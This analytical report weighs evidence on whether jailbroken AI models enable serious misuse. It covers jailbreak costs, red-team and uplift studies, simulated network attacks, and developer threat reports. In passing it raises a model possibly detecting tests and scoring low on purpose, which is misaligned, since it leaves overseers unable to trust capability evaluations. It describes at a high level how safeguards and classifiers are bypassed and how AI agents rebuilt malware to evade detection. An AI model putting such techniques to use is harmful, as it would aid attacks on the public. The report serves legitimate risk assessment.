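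The figures for the weaker models may be too high, since they assume an attacker who puts in little effort. The technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that expert guidance found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in the two susceptible models as random search did, and that those jailbreaks were more likely to work in several domains at once. FAR.AI also tested earlier versions, and neither method found a universal jailbreak in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in the newer Grok 4.5, but in every other domain it found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. This is the pattern Davies describes, in which a company strengthens the part it worries about most.

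FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which other companies already run defenses. If so, the low prices are evidence of which developers have adopted those defenses, and only weak evidence of the technology's limits.

### Results from journalists, companies and the autumn of 2026

People with no special access also jailbreak models. For *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025), NBC News reporters used one simple jailbreak on several OpenAI models and asked for help with weapons and other crimes. It worked 93 percent of the time on o4-mini, an older model still available in ChatGPT, and 49 percent of the time on GPT-5-mini. On two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b, it worked 243 times out of 250. GPT-5, the flagship model, refused in all 20 tests. The leading models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also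 refused when the reporters used the jailbreak to ask about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

GPT-5's perfect score is limited evidence that it is hard to jailbreak. If the jailbreak worked on GPT-5 one time in eight, the model would still refuse 20 times in a row about 7 percent of the time. NBC also tested only one jailbreak. Davies mentions that his team had worked with OpenAI on GPT-5 and had found and reported several attacks.

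Models' safeguards against producing graphic images are weaker than their safeguards against helping with weapons. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Mindgard used a fairly simple jailbreak to make ChatGPT produce graphic sexual and violent pictures, and that it also worked on Grok. This is a problem for both companies, but even a large amount of such material would be little evidence about the risk of mass casualties.

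The newest results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, which covers the chemical and biological safeguards of 54 models. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, that chance was 1.4 percent for requests about chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7 and 6.2 percent.

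Repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9 percent chance each time would more likely than not have succeeded by the 24th. At 1.4 percent it would take 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because a wording that has failed will often fail again and an attacker may learn from each refusal. Still, more attempts give an attacker a better chance, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan also found that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. However, a developer's monitoring should notice 50 weapons requests from one account. Each success is also only one answer, so these rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

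Gray Swan also ran a public contest from November 16 to 27. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to anonymized models, and 2.8 percent of the messages produced a jailbreak. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, jailbroke a model at least once. Attempts succeeded 11.4 percent of the time against the easiest model and 0.3 percent of the time against the hardest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. If the messages were spread evenly over the models, participants still jailbroke the hardest one several hundred times in twelve days.

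Testers with privileged access can see which layer of protection is working. Three weeks before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio several versions of the model, including some with safeguards switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version without classifiers that rarely refused the requests in one of the group's benchmarks, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would not have known that the classifiers were providing almost all of the protection for a time.

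### How strong the premise is

Up to late 2025, people could jailbreak nearly every frontier model that outsiders tested seriously. AISI's experts succeeded every time, in minutes or hours.

The claim needs more care for 2026. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak in four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that it was deliberately not the hardest possible test, since it left out attackers who adjust each attempt after a refusal. AISI's experts presumably do adjust, and they had a record of breaking everything they tested. A separately reported jailbreak led to the suspension of Fable 5 that year. FAR.AI also says that it held some attacks back and that its result is not a certificate of safety.

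Suppose the 1,500 attacks had been a random sample of everything FAR.AI's program could produce. If none worked, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 500 of all possible combinations would. But the program can produce a vast number of combinations, so many working ones might remain. The calculation also doesn't cover attacks made of other ingredients.

A clean result can also go out of date, because a model can become more or less cautious after it is tested. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and it now repeats one of its tests regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' results stayed flat between early October and early November, but the share of harmless biology questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent. Developers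 can evidently change how cautious a model is without releasing a new one.

Some successful jailbreaks never become public. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions that AISI had previously shared its results mainly with governments and AI companies, and the trends report doesn't name the models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that non-disclosure agreements keep researchers from publishing what they find, and that testing can violate a developer's terms of use. Companies also have a reason to play down the severity of what researchers report to them. Gleave's organization tests models for developers before release, so he has direct experience of these problems and a stake in how they are resolved. The public record therefore probably understates how often people jailbreak these models.

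A fair statement of the premise is that skilled attackers have broken every model they are known to have attacked at length with full freedom to adapt. This now takes hours or days for the best-defended models in the best-defended domains. For a handful of 2026 models, the published tests include no such attack.

### The model an attacker would choose

FAR.AI worries most that people will try another model when one refuses, so the safety of the whole field depends on the weakest frontier model they can reach. NBC found the same problem within a single product. GPT-5 resisted NBC's jailbreak, but ChatGPT switched free users to GPT-5-mini after ten messages in five hours, and the jailbreak worked on GPT-5-mini about half the time.

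Open-weight models are much easier to jailbreak. AISI confirms that removing their safeguards is cheap and takes only basic techniques. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center, warns that releasing such a model may therefore be an irreversible catastrophe.

Some developers of open-weight models seem to do little to prevent jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Another attack on the newer model took about 150 minutes. British and American government testers evaluated the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their evaluation, published by the US standards agency NIST, found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

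So most misuse should be judged by the capability of the best model someone can get working for them in, say, an afternoon, rather than by the number of hours it takes to break the best-guarded hosted model. In December 2025, AISI put the gap between the best open and closed models at four to eight months, depending on the benchmark, which fits Astral Codex Ten's estimate of about six.

The exception is any ability that only the newest models have. The Kimi K3 tests included a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and the most capable American models to step 28.5. If that difference carries over to real networks, the safeguards on the leading models restrict an ability that attackers can't yet get by downloading a model. AISI claims only that strong safeguards give defenders an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare before an ability becomes cheap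 and widespread.

Safeguards on the best models can't have done much to prevent a catastrophe that a somewhat weaker model could have enabled, because in July 2026 an attacker could have jailbroken two of the four leading models for less than $300 each. Monitoring and bans might still have stopped the attacker, since FAR.AI's figure covers only the API credits needed to find an attack. But neither would stop someone running an open-weight model themselves, and nobody has publicly attributed a catastrophe to one of those models.

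### A compliant answer and a useful one

A red-team test stops when the model complies. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because its measure doesn't capture whether the information is correct or whether a novice could follow it. The Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system reflects a similar caution. Reviewers score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. According to Tom's Hardware, the added capability limits how far the other three scores can raise or lower the result.

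In the pilot of a benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of the internet, graders considered almost a third of models' responses to requests for help with preparing attacks to give meaningful uplift, according to CTC Sentinel. That share is worrying, but the graders judged only the text, and no one in the test tried to act on it.

NBC asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to read ten of the answers about biological weapons that its reporters had gotten from oss-120b. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources, and she thought they were unlikely to work together as instructions. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told NBC that such advice is still very hard to put into practice, but that having an endlessly patient expert who answers every question is better than having none.

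## Controlled experiments: how much a jailbroken model helps an attacker

Batalis and Donoughe judged text. To measure uplift, researchers have to give the same task to people with and without a model and compare how they do, or let the model attempt the whole task alone. These experiments test the capability reply directly. Their results support it for biology up to mid-2025, the date of the newest models known to have been tested this way in a laboratory, but undermine it for hacking from spring 2026 on.

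### What a jailbreak costs the model

Jailbreaking may make a model less capable. Many jailbreaks disguise a request or surround it with long instructions, and the model has to work through the disguise or the instructions before it can answer. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large, it would help explain why jailbreaks have done so little damage, since an attacker who got past the safeguards would be left with a much weaker assistant.

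In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and two colleagues, all at Anthropic, measured the jailbreak tax on five of the company's Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to the much more capable Opus 4.6. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, to harmless biology questions from five multiple-choice tests. They assumed that a jailbreak would degrade dangerous answers as much as harmless ones. They tried ten ways of wording each question and kept the best score, as a patient attacker would.

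On average, jailbreaking reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 33.1 percent and that of Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, by 7.7 percent. Stronger models could usually work out what a disguised question said, which weaker models often couldn't do. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every test than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8 percent on the test that required the most reasoning and 12 percent on the one that required the least. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task by itself instead of answering questions, and a handful of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40 percent on average.

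Losses like these compound. Suppose a project takes 20 steps and all of them must go right. A 7.7 percent loss at each step would cut the attacker's chance of finishing to a fifth of what it would be with an unguarded model, and a 33.1 percent loss would cut it to about a three-thousandth. (Attackers can check an answer and ask again, so the real penalty is smaller.)

The strongest attack that Zhu and colleagues tested, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2 percent. UK AISI researchers developed this automated method, which also got past Anthropic's classifiers 92 to 100 percent of the time in a test with 25 harmful biology prompts. The next best jailbreak got 84 percent of the prompts through on two of three models and reduced accuracy by 10 to 14 percent. Some very elaborate jailbreaks also got through fairly often but reduced the model's ability by about a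 third, and the classifiers stopped nearly everything else. An attacker without the best method therefore still loses some of the model's ability.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe. That seems right, and their conclusion is more credible because it is unwelcome to their employer. The tax probably did make older hosted models less useful to attackers, but it never protected anyone from people who used open-weight models. Nikolić and colleagues, who formalized the idea in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), found that retraining a model to remove its safeguards barely reduced its ability.

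### Planning a biological attack

Early experiments on biological uplift evaluated only written plans. In 2023, researchers at RAND, a US policy research institute, compared plans for biological attacks written by people who had a language model with plans written by people who had only the internet. In 2024 they reported no statistically significant difference.

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes similar trials that Anthropic later ran with its newer models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

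Of two trials with similar designs, one found no effect with 2023 models and the other found a clear effect with 2025 models, as the capability reply predicts. The comparison is loose because the participants and graders were different and Anthropic was testing its own product. Both trials also graded written plans, and a plan that scores well could still fail in a laboratory.

People usually expect failure there because of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial of basic procedures and found that people with Claude did no better than people with only the internet. But both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many believe. The trial had eight participants, too few to settle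 the question.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) go much further in the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They asked three 2024 models for guidance on producing live poliovirus and report that the instructions were accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to biological weapons, and that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security.

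This is evidence about the quality of the answers. Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group, and an expert talking with a model can recognize a wrong answer, which a novice often can't. Their claim is also a problem for the capability reply. One of the three models, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so anyone with enough computing power could have had its help without safeguards since 2024. If the model could guide a motivated person to a weapon, the weakness of the models can't explain why nobody has used one that way. The explanation would have to be a shortage of such people or the practical difficulties of a real attack.

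### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly how much a jailbroken model would help a novice if the jailbreak did not make the model less capable.

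For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and measure RNA. Participants received training in safety and in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work or told them which materials to use. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

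The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks of growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference of one person is not evidence that the models helped or hurt.

The models seemed to help a little on individual tasks, with the group using them having a higher success rate on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the internet-only group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model,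 they estimated that people with models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

The effect was weak partly because the models made mistakes that novices couldn't catch. In the DNA task, they frequently gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Participants with models first ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. Forty percent of them never showed a model a picture of their work. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while participants without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

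Experts had expected models to help much more. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, and a separate panel of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 27 and 12 percent. Both groups thus expected models to more than double the success rate. If these people were typical, experts overestimated both how much models helped novices in 2025 and how well novices would do alone.

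The UK government gave a more worrying account two months before the trial appeared. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the most advanced systems have helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model can help more beginners complete a single task, as the cell results suggest, while nearly all of them still fail to finish the sequence.

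### What the null result leaves open

So few people finished the central tasks that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The pooled estimate is more informative because it uses every task, but Hong and colleagues chose the pooling method after seeing how few people had finished.

Even so, the trial is better evidence about mid-2025 models than the absence of attacks is. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, two years without attacks favor "no uplift" over a doubling by only 1.1 to 1. The trial can't exclude a doubling either, but its upper limit of about 2.6 for a typical task makes it look unlikely that novices get the enormous uplifts that would have made those two years surprising.

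A modest gain at each step could still compound over a long project. If a project had ten steps and a model raised a novice's chance at each one from 50 to 71 percent, a 1.42-fold gain, the chance of finishing would rise from about one in 1,000 to one in 30. The trial found no sign of this compounding. The pooled estimate for the whole sequence of three central tasks was 1.32, lower than for a single typical task. But this is weak evidence, because the sequence had only three tasks and nearly everyone failed to finish it.

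The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because the participants had an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials and didn't have to join the separate tasks into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether novices could set up a working laboratory. The trial also didn't test whether a model would help much with these practical barriers.

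In other ways the participants were worse off than an attacker would be. They worked alone, for a fixed number of weeks, and couldn't study between sessions. They were also beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who know the field can spot a model's errors and ask better questions, which would explain why trained scientists seem to gain more from AI than the novices did. A jailbroken model may therefore improve a graduate student's chances more than a beginner's, but the trial had no graduate-level group to test this.

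The biggest gap in this evidence is its date, because OpenAI's GPT-5 came out only in the last weeks of the trial and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of models from 2026. Written tests suggest that biological ability may not have jumped since then. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in November 2026 but reported mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's own biology tests. He is also a little worried that a model might recognize a test and score low on purpose, since OpenAI found more signs that this model can detect tests.

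If models' biological ability has leveled off, the 2025 trial may remain a fair guide for longer than its title implies. But high scores on written tests did not predict laboratory results well in 2025, so flat scores are weak evidence about laboratory results in 2026.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Hacking experiments are simpler because a model can do nearly all the work on a computer. UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. The 32-step attack on a company's network that testers gave Kimi K3 takes place in one of these ranges, "The Last Ones". AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

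A test like this has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift. Uplift depends on who is attacking. An expert who gives the job to a model saves 20 hours of work, but someone who couldn't have carried out the attack alone gains far more, because the model replaces the skill they lack.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models in 2024 could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. No model completed the attack until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. Before April 2025, no model had solved any of them.

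Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the attack, in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later gave the figure as 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to take over Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial site, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

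AISI also estimates how quickly these abilities are growing by measuring how long human experts need for the hacking tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this time doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend by a wide margin. The estimates are imprecise because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

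Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the cyber test "The Last Ones". A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, so price is not going to stop many attackers.

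These ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The model starts inside the network, nobody is watching, and it is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against strong defenses.

### A network with stronger defenses

To find out, AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does secret commercial research, and its protections include encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that looks for intrusions on each machine. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released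 in 2026 would solve it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

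The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists most of them. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and no security team was watching. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. An error in the network's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI described this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*), although the models still had no passwords or other login details.

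Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's computer security agency, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The second point matters more here because attackers can choose weakly defended targets, and schools, hospitals and small agencies rarely have a security team watching the network at night.

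AISI also ran the models with their safeguards off. Someone who jailbreaks the public version has to keep the jailbreak working for many hours, and may end up with a weaker model than the one AISI tested. The nearest evidence of such weakening is the 40 percent loss that Zhu and colleagues measured on a task the model carried out by itself, though it comes from one preliminary experiment in biology. Monitoring of the public version would also be more likely to catch a 15-hour intrusion than a single forbidden question.

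Still, it is now hard to argue that the models are too weak. An unguarded model has been able to take over a small, poorly defended network since April 2026, and a hardened but unmonitored network since September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Finding out whether criminals and governments actually use models this way requires records of real misuse.

### When developers treated their models as dangerous

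Developers had already been making similar judgments about their own models. The table lists the main times Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the most detailed published policies, treated a model as having reached a capability threshold. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's levels, and Critical is the more dangerous. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 is for help with new kinds.

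| Date | Model | What the developer decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Turned on stronger protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Treated as High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | Treated as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution |
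| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Treated as past CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and High in AI self-improvement, a first for a public OpenAI release |

"As a precaution" means that the developer could no longer rule the ability out. The developer hadn't shown that the model had it.

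We can check Anthropic's 2025 judgment against Hong and colleagues' trial, because participants could use Claude Opus 4. Even with its classifiers off and rival companies' best models alongside it, it didn't noticeably increase the number of novices who completed the central tasks. Anthropic therefore seems to have acted before the danger arrived, at least for complete beginners. Precautions are meant to come early, but this means the 2025 dates in the table mark when companies became worried, and we can't use them as the dates when a jailbreak became dangerous.

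The September 2026 decision has much better support. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra found two such flaws during testing and used them in attacks. Three months later, AISI's results on Zero Energy independently pointed the same way.

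### When the quiet record began to count

The limited harm from jailbroken models became a real test of worst-case arguments in about April 2026, and only for hacking. The limited harm before then mostly shows that weak models did little damage, which both sides expected. For biology, the date is unknown. The best experiment found that models gave novices little help in mid-2025, and nobody has published an experiment that would show whether this has changed.

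Eight months is a short time. In the earlier illustration of a fifty-fold uplift, eight quiet months would favor "no uplift" by about five to one if safeguards stopped nobody, but by only 1.2 to 1 if they stopped nine attackers in ten.

The choice between those two figures matters because developers tightened their safeguards over the same months. Anthropic introduced its real-time classifiers for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4. By the time GPT-6 Astra appeared, OpenAI had set the public version to refuse advanced requests such as writing working exploits, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos 5. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra has its strongest safeguards yet. It also found that its two GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, and had to adjust when they refuse. Overall, though, hosted models became harder to misuse over the same period that they became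 more useful to attackers.

Open-weight models remain the cleaner test. If the gap of four to seven months held, unguarded models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview was in April would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that it measured the gap on abilities up to February 2026, and that open models may not repeat the jumps that came afterward. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, still short of Mythos Preview's 22. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, British experts think open-weight models could match the Astra models' hacking abilities in 2027. If hacking doesn't become markedly more destructive in the year or two after that, the capability reply will be much harder to defend for hacking, unless defenders have improved their networks just as quickly.

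## Misuse found on live systems: hacking, espionage and fraud

Experiments show what a model could do for an attacker. To learn how attackers actually use models, researchers have examined large collections of ordinary conversations, and developers have investigated suspicious accounts on their own services.

### Two million ordinary conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) analyzed 2,224,629 conversations between people and language models. Nearly 2 million came from two large public collections of chatbot traffic. About 78,000 came from attendees at two DEF CON hacker conferences, and about 91,000 came from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their most unusual chats.

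An automated filter scored the user's text and the model's text in each conversation for toxic language. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's text did. They found 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures. By this measure, a third of attempts worked, and successful jailbreaks made up 1.6 percent of all conversations.

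These counts are a poor guide to dangerous misuse because they would count it as a jailbreak when someone swears at a chatbot and gets an obscene joke back, but not when someone politely asks for help breaking into a company and gets it. Creo and colleagues ignored what users intended because it is hard to measure reliably. They also read a sample of the DEF CON and ShareGPT chats and found that most of them weren't jailbreak attempts.

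The study's main question was how sophisticated jailbreak attempts are. On a subset of about 104,000 conversations, it compared successful jailbreaks, failed ones and normal conversations on measures such as the length of the user's messages, the variety of the vocabulary, and how easily a language model could predict the text. The differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons, and even the largest, in length, was small. If you repeatedly drew one message from a successful jailbreak and one from a normal conversation, the same group's message would be longer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

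Users' messages also didn't become more complex over time in the one collection with dates over a long enough period. The models' answers in that collection became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They conclude that ordinary jailbreakers are "stuck" at a certain level and that defenders can hope to get ahead of them for good. But they call this balance fragile, because researchers could publish much better attacks that everyone else then copies.

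I take the study's conclusion about everyday users seriously, but I wouldn't extend it to criminals. Simply worded requests can still add up to a complex attack, because someone can divide a break-in into twenty of them. Serious criminals also have little reason to post their chats on a public website. The study shows that a great many people get a model to misbehave, but it provides almost no evidence about how many people are trying to do serious harm, which is N in the earlier formula.

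### How a threat report is made

Developers can examine the users whom the public collections miss. An investigation may begin with a blocked request, a pattern in an account's activity, or a tip from outside. Investigators then read the conversations, work out which accounts belong to the same people, and compare what they find with public research on known groups. They ban the accounts, adjust the safeguards, and pass information to authorities and other companies. The developer then publishes a selection of the cases.

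Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed of these threat reports. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, covert propaganda, surveillance, fraud and weapons development, as well as five cases of biological research that could be used to cause harm.

Threat reports are valuable because investigators can read what an attacker asked for, often while the operation is still in preparation. They see much less of what the attacker does outside the chat. Anthropic relies on public sources and other companies' data to find out what happened to propaganda produced with Claude. OpenAI has found that many attackers use several companies' models, so each company sees only part of those operations.

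Attackers may also write false claims in their chats. On October 8, 2026, OpenAI described a Russian influence operation whose staff used ChatGPT to write internal reports on their successes. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the staff had also asked for help finding incidents they could take credit for but had no part in. An investigator who believed such reports would overestimate the damage.

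Anthropic writes that its published cases aren't typical misuse, and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That makes sense for warning other companies, but it means we can't use the cases to work out how common misuse is. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects. Nobody outside the company knows what share of the serious cases it has published.

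A rough estimate would be possible if developers compared lists. Suppose all the attackers use both companies' models, OpenAI catches 50 operations, Anthropic catches 40, and 10 are on both lists. Anthropic has then caught a fifth of the operations that OpenAI knows about. If it catches the same share of the rest, its 40 are a fifth of about 200 operations, and 120 have escaped both companies. (The numbers are illustrative. Developers also share tips, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.)

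Anthropic also has an interest in these cases. It sells a product whose safety is part of its appeal, has long argued that AI is dangerous, and in the same report accuses seven Chinese rivals of covertly copying its models' abilities. But admitting that spies and thieves used its product for months is embarrassing. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's team for disrupting such operations and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about these cases only because Anthropic investigated them. He thinks companies will stop publishing such findings if nobody rewards or requires it.

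So it helps a great deal when somebody else has seen the same operation. In July 2026, two months before Anthropic, Microsoft described the Russian hackers' method of attacking hotel guests and linked the activity to a branch of the same Russian group.

### Four hacking operations

Anthropic links the first of its hacking cases to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used them to attack guests, with a particular interest in Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, stole the software for a drone's vision system, and used Claude to analyze that software. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records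 from a government technology agency in North Africa.

This group used AI at every stage, and its most worrying use came after the break-in. Security companies normally hinder spies by learning to recognize their malicious software, forcing them to write more. Here, AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's tools and rebuilt any that were detected until they no longer were. The human operators intervened mostly to adjust the automated process. Anthropic concludes that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around such detection faster than defenders can update it. Defenders can still look for suspicious behavior, which is harder to disguise than a file.

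ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Several people Anthropic suspects of being affiliates used Claude to look for exposed passwords and access codes, find their way around unfamiliar systems, and extract data. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into software companies that serve other businesses and reached those customers' data, affecting about 200 organizations in one case and thousands in another. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen access code to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

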